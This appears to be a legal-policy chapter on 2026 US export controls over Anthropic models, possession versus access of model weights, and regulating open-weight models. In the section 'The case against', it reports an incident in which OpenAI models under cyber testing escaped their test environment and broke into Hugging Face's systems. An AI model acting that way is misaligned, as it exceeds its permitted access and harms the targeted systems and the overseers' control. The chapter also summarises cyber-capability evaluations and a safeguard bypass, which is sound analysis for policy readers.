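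Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions Lutnick relied on. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. BIS does this by privately sending the company an "is informed" letter, which takes effect without the public consultation that usually precedes a new rule.

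The licence requirement applied well beyond those countries. A "foreign person" is anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any company incorporated outside the United States. The term covers a Canadian engineer working in Anthropic's American offices on a temporary visa. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to that engineer there counts as exporting it to Canada.

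Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a transparent statutory process.

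Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick partly relaxed the restrictions. His second letter removed the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex and to their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's own foreign staff could also use Mythos 5 again. The letter did not lift the controls on Fable 5.

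Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, citing BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks they now presented. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests. Mythos 5 returned only to a set of trusted American organisations, so access remained restricted after the licence requirement ended. Anthropic continued to coordinate with the government on readmitting other partners.

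### Why it was new to treat access as an export

Most of Anthropic's customers reach its models through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send prompts and receive answers. The weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. For 17 years BIS had told companies that providing such services did not count as exporting the software or computers behind them.

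In a January 2009 opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that renting out computing capacity falls outside the EAR because the provider ships no controlled items to the user. It also said that the provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality. BIS kept an exception for Americans who knew that a service would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work, so some services were already controlled because of their purpose.

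The 2011 opinion on foreign IT staff followed from the same reasoning. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) then extended that reasoning to software that customers use on a remote server without downloading. The user sends data and receives processed data, so no software is exported. In DeButts's (2014) view, the three opinions together fully explained how cloud companies could lawfully serve foreign customers without export authorisation. A user of Fable 5 similarly sends a prompt and receives an answer.

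The deemed-export rule fits no better. It requires a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user never sees the weights, architecture or source code. Access by Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights probably is a release, so the part of the directive that covered them had the firmest legal basis. But *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) observes that this part could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, which would make it self-defeating.

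### The government's case

The government's factual case was that an adversary could use Fable 5 to attack American systems. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the government reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort because Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. He acknowledged that other departments had not reviewed the letter as they would a licence application, but said no such review was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026).

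Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive capabilities gave the concern about foreign military intelligence some factual basis, but calls it unprecedented to require licences for every foreign person because of it. Covering every foreign person makes some sense if the fear is diversion, since an intelligence service can open an account through a company in a third country. However, it can also use an American company, which the directive would have allowed Anthropic to serve.

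Commerce could defend the legal theory by pointing to distillation, for example, and arguing that a rival who collects enough answers to train a student model has in effect received the technology itself. Harvard Law Review counters with an analogy to software, where the deemed-export rule excludes object code (the version of a program that a machine executes) even though specialists can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. Distillation also requires many queries, so the argument supports limits on query volume and checks on suspicious accounts better than a ban on asking a single question.

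The stronger argument is about the model's answers. The EAR covers information "necessary" for developing or using other controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably includes some answers, such as ones that would enable a cyberattack. BIS left room for this reading in its 2014 opinion, where it said that there "may be export of technology" even when no software is exported. On that theory, an answer containing a working attack tool could be an export, but a recipe or a contract summary could not. To justify cutting off all of the model's answers, Commerce would have to show that the safeguards could not block the dangerous ones, which was the point in dispute.

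The department has not had to prove its theory in court, although one customer sued over the directive. The House had already passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give BIS express power over remote access. A new law can avoid the argument by regulating access directly, without treating it as an export.

### Lists of trusted users and control of copies

The 26 June letter changed the criterion for access as well as the number of permitted users. The original directive restricted access by each person's nationality, which Anthropic could not check. The annex named organisations and covered their foreign employees, so Anthropic could comply by checking which organisation an account belonged to.

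Other developers have also used lists. Mayer Brown describes an unnamed company that announced on the same day that it would release its new models first to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. The description fits OpenAI, whose model had just gone through government reviews that the company called unsustainable, according to Axios. The developer presented the arrangement as a short-term step towards a wider release. Anthropic's Glasswing programme had a narrower purpose, giving cyber defenders a version of the model with fewer safeguards than the public one.

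A list of approved users can control access because the host can remove an organisation and end its use within minutes. Removing a hospital from a list of approved weight holders would make its copy unlawful, but the file would still work. Withdrawing access does not, however, recall an answer that a user has already saved or a student model that a rival has already trained.

The speed that makes withdrawal effective also harms lawful users. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government bodies in allied countries lost the models without warning or any contractual remedy. Defenders also lost Mythos 5, even though it was offered through a small programme with known partners, where selective withdrawal should be easiest. Attackers could turn to other models. Anthropic tested several, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and found that all could produce the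 same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is right, the shutdown denied attackers little of what the Amazon report had revealed.

A list also gives considerable power to whoever keeps it. Lutnick reserved the right to change the annex "at any time". In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked what criteria would be used to decide whether to restore access, and who would apply them. A drafter can answer such questions in advance by publishing the conditions for joining a list and requiring reasons for removal. The law can also let existing users keep access for a short period unless the danger is immediate. Before an emergency, providers would need to know who their important customers are, so that an order aimed at one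 of them doesn't shut out everyone.

### A definition clause

The following clause brings these points together. The 14-day period is only a suggestion, and the law would define covered models and clusters separately.

1. A person possesses model weights if the person has custody or control of a copy and knows which model it is or derives from.
2. A person controls a copy if the person is able to run it, copy it or pass it on, alone or by arrangement with others.
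3. A "copy" includes an encrypted, compressed, altered or divided copy, and any part from which the person could restore a working model.
4. A person does not possess a copy that the person:
   - holds only in encrypted form, with neither the key nor any arrangement to obtain it;
   - has deleted and cannot recover with tools and skills readily available to that person; or
   - received unintentionally, if the person does not use it or pass it on, and deletes or reports it within 14 days of learning which model it is.
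5. A person possesses a compute cluster if the person can decide who uses it and can disconnect any user. If nobody else meets this test, the owner possesses the cluster. A lender does so only after taking it over.
6. A person has access to a model or cluster if the person can use it while someone else possesses it. Access alone is not possession.
7. An employer possesses what its staff hold for their work. A member of staff possesses only what he or she keeps for other purposes.

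Under this clause, the hospital group possesses its copy of the model and its 16 GPUs. Doctors who use the model have access. A contractor that stores an encrypted backup without the key does not possess the model, so the hospital can use an unlicensed contractor.

A university that runs a cluster possesses it, and the researchers who submit jobs have access. If a visiting company uploads its own weights, the company possesses them. The university also possesses them if it can read the file and learns which model it is, so it has a reason to let visitors keep their own encryption keys and thereby avoid possession. Letting visitors keep the keys is good for privacy but makes the university less able to notice a stolen model, so a drafter may want to add a separate duty to respond to warnings.

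The data centre in Malaysia possesses the chips, and its 40 customers, including the one with a Chinese parent company, have access to them, however many they rent. A ban on Chinese-owned companies possessing chips would therefore not stop that customer from renting them, and a legislator who wants to restrict such rentals would have to regulate access expressly. The customer would still possess any weights that it uploads and controls.

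A person who downloads a leaked model has custody of a copy. If the post offering the download named the model, the person possesses it as soon as the file arrives. Someone who discovers the model months later in a large archive of unrelated files has 14 days after learning what it is to delete or report it. Friends who send prompts to the model on that person's machine have only access, which ends when the machine is turned off. If the holder sends them the file, each of them possesses a copy, even if the holder later deletes the original.

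## When most holders have done nothing wrong

Most people and companies that hold AI models or chips appear to have ordinary reasons for doing so, and their possession is not evidence of wrongdoing. A control on items like these needs either a way to identify the few dangerous holders or a reason to restrict everyone.

### How common lawful holding is

In a joint report published in November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China found that American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models was already wide but hard to track. Airbnb, one of the companies they examined, uses models from China's Alibaba in customer support, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reports that Thomson Reuters reviews documents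 with a model adapted from Alibaba's Qwen. The committees' chairmen consider the trend dangerous, but they recognised in a letter that companies may choose these models for their capability, cost and customisation (quoted in House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

The most quoted figures come from OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to many models. According to the committees' report, cited in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), 60 per cent of American token requests (tokens are fragments of text) went in August to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (eWeek, 2026), citing Bloomberg, gives roughly the same share for Chinese models alone in July.

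Neither figure measures the number of holders. OpenRouter's customers have access to the models but don't possess them, and a company that runs a model on its own hardware doesn't appear in the data. The committees warn that such data could "drastically understate" use.

Surveys come a little closer. In May 2026 SlashData and Mozilla found that 79 per cent of developers adding AI features to their applications used open models, and that 51 per cent of those ran them in production. That is about 40 per cent of the whole group, though some presumably use a copy hosted by someone else. Spending data give a much lower figure. Nolan reports that 6.1 per cent of the AI-buying businesses tracked by Ramp, a payments company, paid for platforms serving open models in July, up from 4.5 per cent in January. That count would also miss companies that host a free model themselves.

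Downloads are far more numerous. UC Today reports 942 million for Qwen and 476 million for Meta's Llama as of February 2026. Automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly, so there must be far fewer holders than downloads. But even at an average of a thousand downloads per holder, there would be about 1.4 million holders.

Large clusters have fewer and better-known owners. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), companies of all kinds owned about 80 per cent of AI supercomputer performance that year, while governments and universities owned about 15 per cent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Google alone has the equivalent of five million H100s, roughly a quarter of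 the world total. On that estimate, the university with 1,000 H100s has about one twenty-thousandth of the total.

Smaller owners are harder to identify. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes a significant minority of computing power to "Other" customers and says that no definitive breakdown exists. A large holding also does not suggest that its owner is training a frontier model, since Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably goes to other work.

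None of these sources includes a count of harmful holders, but at least some users do cause harm. The House Homeland Security Committee describes a series of breaches at South Korean banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used an open-source security-testing tool powered by a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

### What possession proves

Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose that 10,000 people hold a particular model and 10 of them intend to cause harm. If investigators learn only that someone holds the model, the probability that this person intends to cause harm is 0.1 per cent.

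Bayes' rule gives the effect of further evidence. Write H for "this holder is harmful", N for "this holder is harmless" and E for the evidence. P(H | E) means the probability of H given E. The rule says:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(N | E) = P(E | N) × P(N) / P(E)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(E), which is often the hardest part to estimate:

P(H | E) / P(N | E) = [P(H) / P(N)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | N)]

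The odds that a holder is harmful, given the evidence, equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more likely a harmful holder is to produce the evidence than a harmless one. Here the starting odds are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. A probability of 50 per cent means odds of 1 to 1, so the likelihood ratio must be 999. To reach 90 per cent, or odds of 9 to 1, it must be 8,991.

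Few kinds of evidence are that strong. Suppose that 8 of the 10 harmful holders have stripped out the model's refusals, but so have 200 of the harmless ones, including security researchers and novelists. Harmful holders are then about 40 times as likely as harmless ones to have a stripped model, but investigators who looked into everyone with one would find 8 harmful people among 208, or just under 4 per cent. The red flags that suppliers look for have the same problem.

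If a harmful holder is 32 times as likely as a harmless one to show each of two signs, and the signs are independent, together they give a likelihood ratio of 1,024. That is just enough to raise the probability that the holder is harmful above 50 per cent. Signs that are not independent add less. Anonymous payment and a hidden network address often reflect the same preference for privacy, so multiplying their ratios would count that preference twice.

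A ban could raise the proportion of holders who are harmful. If 95 per cent of the harmless holders gave up the model and only 2 of the 10 harmful ones did, about 500 harmless and 8 harmful holders would remain. Harmful holders would then make up 1.6 per cent of the total, sixteen times the earlier proportion but still very low. The ban would have removed 2 harmful holders and taken a lawful tool from about 9,500 other people, though it might also deter new harmful holders.

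The people who hold a leaked model may be quite different from those who hold a popular download. Suppose only 100 people had a stolen frontier model and 30 of them meant harm. Possession alone would then imply a 30 per cent chance that a given holder meant harm, and evidence only two and a third times as likely to come from a harmful holder as from a harmless one would raise that to 50 per cent. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate why a drafter should consider who holds each kind of model before putting both in the same offence.

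A 0.1 per cent probability may still justify some precaution if the possible harm is large enough. Asking 10,000 holders to fill in a form is a small burden and, unlike convicting them, does not accuse any of them of wrongdoing.

### Can possession be a wrong in itself?

In *Policing Possession* (2001), the legal scholar Markus Dubber attacked possession offences as a successor to the old vagrancy laws, which let the police remove people they thought dangerous without proving that those people had done anything. Possession is a relation between a person and an object. It is usually easy to prove, and a court can convict on it without deciding what the person did or meant to do.

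Andrew Ashworth's objection in *The Unfairness of Risk-Based Possession Offences* (2011) is about responsibility. A possessed object normally causes harm only if the holder or someone else makes a further decision. Holders who have not decided to cause harm can still choose not to, and a law that punishes them for the risk alone treats them as if they had already chosen to. On this view, the state should have to prove that the holder intended harm or had some comparable involvement in it.

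The usual reply is that some things are too dangerous for people to keep on their own judgement. A careful person with a home-made bomb may intend no harm, but the neighbours bear the risk of an accident, a burglary or a change of mind, and they cannot check how careful the person is. Only a common rule about who may keep explosives can reassure them. Antony Duff's work on regulatory offences gives this argument a moral basis. He argues that people who exempt themselves from a reasonable safety rule because they trust their own competence claim a privilege that they deny to everyone else. The wrong is keeping the thing without permission, so the prosecution need not prove a plan to use it.

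How far this reply extends to model weights depends on who else can get them. A burglar who steals the hospital's open-weight model gains a file that was already free to download, so the hospital's copy adds almost nothing to the danger its neighbours face. Each copy of a leaked closed model does add to the danger while the leak is small, because the file can spread from it, but adds almost nothing once the file is widely available. The case for punishing bare possession is therefore strongest early in a leak.

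Greater capability makes the reply stronger but does not remove this limit. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that in September 2026 an American developer found that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete cyber exploits at about the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anyone can strip its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. This is a serious reason to worry about publishing such a model, but a weaker reason to prosecute the thousandth person to download it, because that download changes very little.

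American courts have dealt with a version of this problem in gun cases. Harold Staples owned a rifle of a type normally sold as semi-automatic, meaning that it fires once per trigger pull. Someone had filed down one part and fitted others so that it could fire continuously, which made it legally a machine gun. Possessing an unregistered machine gun carried up to ten years in prison. Staples said that the rifle had never fired automatically while he had it and that he did not know it could. The trial judge refused to tell the jury that the government had to prove he knew.

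In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court reversed Staples's conviction. The statute did not mention knowledge, but Justice Thomas, writing for the Court, relied on the long American tradition of widespread lawful gun ownership. He reasoned that owning a gun does not by itself alert people that they are probably breaking the law, and he doubted that Congress had meant to make felons of people who did not know what their guns could do. The Court distinguished an earlier case about hand grenades, whose owners could hardly be surprised to learn that the law regulated them.

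Staples interpreted one statute, and the Court called its holding narrow, but its reasoning still suits model weights, which are common and look alike. If the download was labelled, the person with the leaked copy is in roughly the grenade owner's position. An engineer whose programming tool fetched a listed model under another name is much closer to Staples.

However, a knowledge requirement does little to protect the hospital, because the hospital knows which model it runs. If the law bans that model, the hospital will need another protection.

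### Requiring a harmful purpose or a harmful design

The most direct way to protect innocent holders is to make purpose part of the offence. In English law, section 6 of the Fraud Act 2006 makes it a crime to possess any article, even an ordinary printer, for use in a fraud. A similar rule for weights would forbid holding a covered model for use in a serious crime. Investigators could prove the purpose from messages, target lists or a log of what the holder asked the model to do.

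This offence answers Ashworth's objection and spares nearly all of the 9,990. It also misses anyone who has not yet formed a plan or has kept quiet about it, the careless holder whose copy a criminal later steals, and the collector who keeps a leaked model out of curiosity. Because the best evidence of purpose often appears only after an attack begins, the offence may add little to the existing law of attempt and conspiracy.

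A second approach is to base the offence on what the object was made for. The United Kingdom's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025 and now the Crime and Policing Act 2026, applied this approach to AI. It created an offence of possessing, making, adapting or supplying an image generator "made or adapted" for producing sexual abuse images of children, with a maximum sentence of five years. As introduced, the clause did not require the prosecution to prove that the holder meant to generate any images. The bill changed on its way through Parliament, so a drafter who borrows from it should use the text of the Act.

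The test works there because offenders make specialised tools by fine-tuning general image models on illegal pictures, and the resulting models have hardly any innocent use. The test does not affect people who hold a general model, even though a determined user might get illegal images out of it. This gap matters less because making or possessing the images is already a serious crime.

Safety testers were a harder problem, because a developer that tests whether a model can produce child sexual abuse images may commit an offence by trying. In November 2025 the UK government tabled amendments to allow authorised testers, including AI companies and child-protection bodies, to do this work. Any control on dangerous models will need a similar provision for safety testers.

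Frontier models fit the design test badly. Their developers build them for general use, and a model that is good at programming is also good at finding software flaws, so a leaked frontier model is not "made" for attacks. It is less clear whether someone who strips out its refusals has "adapted" it for attacks, because the change helps both intruders and defenders whose requests the model used to refuse. A drafter could limit the offence to models fine-tuned on attack data for unauthorised use against systems, but the offence would then cover a few specialised criminal models and miss the general ones, which may be more capable.

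Hacking tools raised the same difficulty twenty years earlier. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, covers programs designed or adapted "primarily" for computer offences. The drafters chose that word as a compromise between two options they had considered. One was to cover only programs designed exclusively for crime, which would have been nearly impossible to prove. The other was to cover every program that could be used for crime, which would have included ordinary administrative software.

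Under Article 6 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, possessing a program is an offence only if the program is designed or adapted primarily for committing computer crimes and the holder intends that someone will use it to commit one. A prosecutor must prove both, so a defender who keeps such a program to study it is not liable. The article also excludes liability for authorised testing and for protecting a computer system. A country may require that a person hold a certain number of items before becoming liable, and may opt out of the possession offence altogether.

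Germany's version, section 202c of its criminal code, shows the problems with leaving some of this out. Since 2007 it has punished anyone who prepares certain computer offences by making, obtaining or supplying a program whose purpose is to commit them. The text has no express exception for testing. Some security researchers took their tools offline, and a security company's manager, a university lecturer and a computer user filed complaints with the Federal Constitutional Court.

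The court dismissed their complaints in 2009 because the section did not cover what they did. Its reading was sensible, but researchers had waited two years for it. Under that reading, the section does not cover a program that is merely suitable for crime. The developer must have intended the program for crime, and there must be outward signs of that intention, for instance in the program's design or in how the developer advertises it. People who obtain real malware for an authorised test are also safe, since they are not preparing an offence.

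Both laws can permit possession of tools that criminals use, such as the testing tool from the South Korean bank breaches. If its developers built it for authorised testing, possessing it is lawful under a design test, however many criminals also use it. Prosecutors would have to rely on each holder's purpose.

### Thresholds, barred persons and exempt classes

A high quantity threshold suits chips and exempts small holders without any inquiry into their motives. A limit of 10,000 H100s exempts hospitals, universities, and almost all laboratories and start-ups. It also exempts everyone who can do damage with a small cluster, including most people who want to run a finished model rather than train one.

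The number of copies someone holds matters little, because a second copy of a model gives its holder no new ability. A drafter could instead count the chips on which the holder can run the model, but this would exempt someone with a leaked copy and no chips. That person could still rent hardware for an afternoon or pass the file to someone who has chips.

A legislature can also bar certain people from possessing something that remains legal for others. American law forbids some people, including those with felony convictions, to possess guns that others may lawfully own. In *Rehaif v. United States* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the government must prove that such defendants knew they belonged to a barred group. A similar law for AI would let anyone possess models and clusters except listed companies, sanctioned individuals and people with relevant convictions. It would place almost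 no burden on everyone else, but it would miss anyone not yet listed and listed companies that work through a front. It would work best against organisations that the government already knows about.

According to Yeni Şafak, the House committees' report recommends prohibiting Chinese-developed models in government systems and federal contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The committees are mainly worried about risks to the systems that contain the models, and other private companies could continue using the models. Hospitals count as critical infrastructure in the United States, so the hospital might have to give up a Chinese model that a software start-up could keep.

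A drafter worried about misuse would probably do the reverse and exempt hospitals as a class. Exemptions for hospitals, universities and accredited security firms are simple to state and can remove most harmless holders from the rule. Suppose the exempt classes include 9,000 of the 9,990 harmless holders and 2 of the 10 harmful ones. The rule then covers 998 people, 8 of them harmful, which raises the harmful share from 0.1 per cent to about 0.8 per cent. It no longer covers the two harmful holders in exempt institutions, perhaps a disgruntled researcher and a student with a stolen password.

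Class exemptions also favour established institutions. An independent researcher or a two-person company may do the same work as a university laboratory without belonging to any recognised class. Applicants will also reorganise to qualify, for example when a company sets up a "research institute" with one employee.

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats toxic chemicals as weapons unless the holder intends them for permitted purposes, such as medicine or protective research, and their types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. The condition on types and quantities gives inspectors something to measure. Under a comparable rule for clusters, inspectors could check whether the number of chips fits the work the holder describes. For weights, they could ask why a hospital, for example, needs a copy of a model that doesn't refuse requests.

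### Grace periods and safe harbours

A ban on possessing model weights also applies to people who obtained them lawfully. Even if the law does not punish the original download, people who do nothing and still have the file after the ban takes effect commit an offence. They need time to learn about the ban and comply.

When most owners of a newly banned object have done nothing wrong, governments have often let them surrender it. In its gun buyback of 1996 and 1997, Australia paid owners for about 650,000 newly prohibited firearms. Unlike a gun, a surrendered disk of weights may not be the only copy, so a scheme for models has to accept a signed statement that the holder has deleted the rest. It would miss anyone who signs but keeps a backup. It may still be worth having for the harmless majority, who mostly want to know how to comply and then be left alone.

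The 14 days in the previous section's definition clause are enough for someone who finds an unwanted file, but far too few for a hospital whose staff use the model every day. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that developers adapt and rename open models and build them into other products without disclosing their origin, and that replacing them can take months. So the hospital may first have to ask its software suppliers what is inside their products. A period of six months or a year would be more realistic, with an extension where sudden removal would endanger patients. However, each extra month also gives a harmful holder more time to use or hide the model.

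The alternative is to let existing holders keep what they have. When Congress banned new machine guns for civilians in 1986, it exempted those that people already lawfully possessed. Each of those guns has a serial number and an entry in a federal register, so an owner can show that it predates the ban. A weights file has neither, and anyone can alter its date. A drafter who wants to protect old downloads must therefore ask holders to register them by a deadline, because otherwise people who obtain the model later could claim to have had it before the ban.

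Registration can then serve as a safe harbour, a rule that protects people who have taken specified steps. For weights, the steps could be registering the copy, restricting which staff can access the file, and reporting its loss. Some companies already take similar precautions. Uren reports that DoorDash, the food delivery company, checks model files against cryptographic hashes and treats the models' outputs as untrusted. For a cluster, the main step would be checking customers.

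The protection should cover only the offence of unauthorised possession. If it also covered what the holder did with the model, criminals could register to escape liability for misusing it. Even a narrow safe harbour would protect an attacker who registers and behaves well until the attack, though the registration would then give investigators a starting point. It also leaves harmless people who never hear of the scheme open to prosecution, so failing to register should carry a lighter penalty than hiding a stolen model. Lawmakers would separately have to decide whether the holder must prove that they took the required steps or the prosecutor must prove that they did not.

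### The four holders under each option

Suppose a new law bans possession of the hospital's model, the leaked model and any cluster above 12 million TPP. Suppose too that the Malaysian data centre has 20,000 H100s and falls within the law. The table shows how each holder fares if the drafter adds only one protection.

| Protection | Hospital | University | Data centre | Leaked copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
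| Harmful purpose required | Spared | Spared | Spared, unless it knowingly helps a harmful tenant | Spared, unless prosecutors prove a purpose |
| "Made or adapted for" crime | Spared | Spared | Spared | Spared, unless altered for attacks |
| Threshold of 10,000 chips | Spared | Spared | Caught | Spared |
| Only listed persons barred | Spared | Spared | Spared, unless the operator is listed | Spared, unless the holder is listed |
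| Hospitals and universities exempt | Spared | Spared | Caught | Caught |
| Grace period | Must delete the model in time | Must shrink the cluster in time | Must shrink the cluster in time | Spared if deleted in time |
| Safe harbour | Spared if registered | Spared if registered | Spared if registered and checking customers | Caught, unless the scheme accepts leaked copies |

The threshold gives the worst result because it catches a data centre that may be respectable and spares the one holder who looked suspicious from the start. The purpose and design tests protect the three organisations well but will usually spare the leaked copy too. Only the class exemption and the safe harbour clearly distinguish the leaked copy from the hospital's model, but the class exemption does not protect the data centre.

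The data centre's Chinese-owned tenant barely changes the table because it only has access to the chips and does not possess them. A safe harbour at least gives the operator a reason to find out who the tenant is.

For weights that someone downloaded lawfully before the ban, combining protections works better than relying on any single one. The hospital could keep its model if it registered within six months, and after that would commit an offence only if it knowingly kept an unregistered copy. If the government wanted the model out of use altogether, it would have to give holders time to replace it and accept that anyone willing to break the law could still get the file.

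Leaked copies need their own rule. Nobody could have downloaded one with the developer's permission, so there are no lawful early holders to protect. The 14 days for deleting or reporting an accidental copy could also cover people who downloaded the file out of curiosity. A court can punish someone for knowingly keeping the file longer than that, without guessing what they would have done with it.

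## Choosing between a ban, a licence and a register

A government can limit the harm from AI models without regulating the people who hold them, by requiring developers to pass a test before they release a model. If it does regulate holders, it can ban possession or allow it only under a licence, which is permission with conditions attached. It can also keep a register, which lets people hold a model as long as they report it.

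People disagree most about whether to regulate at all when it comes to open-weight models, because these models have so many harmless holders and no developer can recall them.

### The case for control, and the Kimi K3 assessment

A developer cannot recall published weights, and how much this matters depends on what the model can do. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), thinks the case for restriction becomes much stronger once models consistently outperform human experts at attacking computer systems.

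Kimi K3 was below that level in July 2026, though it was already useful to an attacker. The main public evidence is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published it on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. Moonshot later released them under a custom licence that lets other organisations run the model on their own hardware, according to TechInformed.

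One of the two tests, ExploitBench, gives a model a known software flaw and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model for cyberattacks a month earlier. But Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

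The other test was the 32-step intrusion that Kimi K3 completed once in ten attempts. The simulated network had about 20 machines in four sections. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once someone gives it a way in. They caution that the simulated network had no defenders, that setting off alarms carried no penalty, and that the designers had deliberately left a route through. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, the testers could run only a few evaluations, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber capability on ExploitBench alone. The model succeeded in one of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

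A low success rate is less reassuring when the attacker has the weights, because no host can close the account after a few failures. Suppose that each attempt succeeds one time in ten and that attempts on different companies are independent. An attacker who tries ten companies has a 65 per cent chance of breaking into at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real networks are harder to break into than the simulated one, so the true figure is probably lower, but the attacker can try more than ten companies.

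The gap in cyber capability between open and closed models has also shrunk this year, according to AISI findings reported in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on short tasks that each require a particular skill and on longer simulated attacks. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the finding is AISI's own. If the trend continues, a policy of leaving open models alone will need regular review.

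### The case against

Some of the people who most need local models are defenders such as authorised security testers, who attack a client's systems with permission and take apart the tools that real attackers use. Mishcon de Reya reports that commercial AI companies regularly refuse to help with this work, even when the tester has a contract and written permission, and that running open weights locally is currently the only reliable alternative. Lawyers whose privileged documents cannot leave their premises also need local models, as do hospitals that are not allowed to send patient records to an outside company.

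Mishcon de Reya has a stake in the answer because it is describing its own practice as well as the industry's. Programmes such as Anthropic's Glasswing can give some defenders a hosted model with fewer refusals, which weakens the argument in their case. These programmes do not help users whose data must stay on site, and the June 2026 directive showed how quickly a government can cut off access.

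The firm's best example is a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models for download. OpenAI was testing the cyber capability of its own closed models, with their refusals reduced, when the models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's defenders were using commercial models that still restricted the capabilities they needed. OpenAI took about ten days to identify the problem. The incident shows that keeping weights closed does not prevent a serious attack, and that restrictions can leave the defender worse equipped than the attacker. But someone with a similarly capable open model could have launched the same attack on purpose, so the incident doesn't show that open weights are safe.

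Mishcon de Reya also argues that capability spreads whatever governments do. Restricting weights hinders less skilled attackers but does little to stop a state that can train its own model or steal one, so closed weights "may buy time" without changing the outcome. That time may matter more than the firm suggests. If developers and their partners can use a closed model to find and repair flaws for six months before attackers have anything comparable, many of the attacks will no longer work.

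The remaining objection is that controls favour large companies, which can pay for tests, lawyers and licences more easily than small open-source teams can. Large companies may also gain customers, because businesses that cannot run a free model themselves have to buy access from someone. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, whose main products are closed, has warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. But companies that publish weights have commercial motives too. Three days after announcing Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity, and publishing the weights lets other companies supply that capacity.

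### Amodei's proposal to test capable models

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the company's position on open weights in July 2026. Mishcon de Reya explains that he regards open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good, and wants mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for smaller developers. He also wants tighter controls on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and action against companies that distil other developers' models on an industrial scale. Some press reports nevertheless presented his position as a call for a ban.

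Critics call this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry leader is shaping the rules to suit itself. They also find it odd for an AI company to object to others copying its outputs when the industry has been sued for training on allegedly pirated books. Mishcon de Reya adds that the argument about China is about which state should have the capability, which may be good American policy but is not a safety argument. The firm still thinks the right structure is to require testing above a capability threshold and exempt small developers, provided that AI companies do not set the threshold alone.

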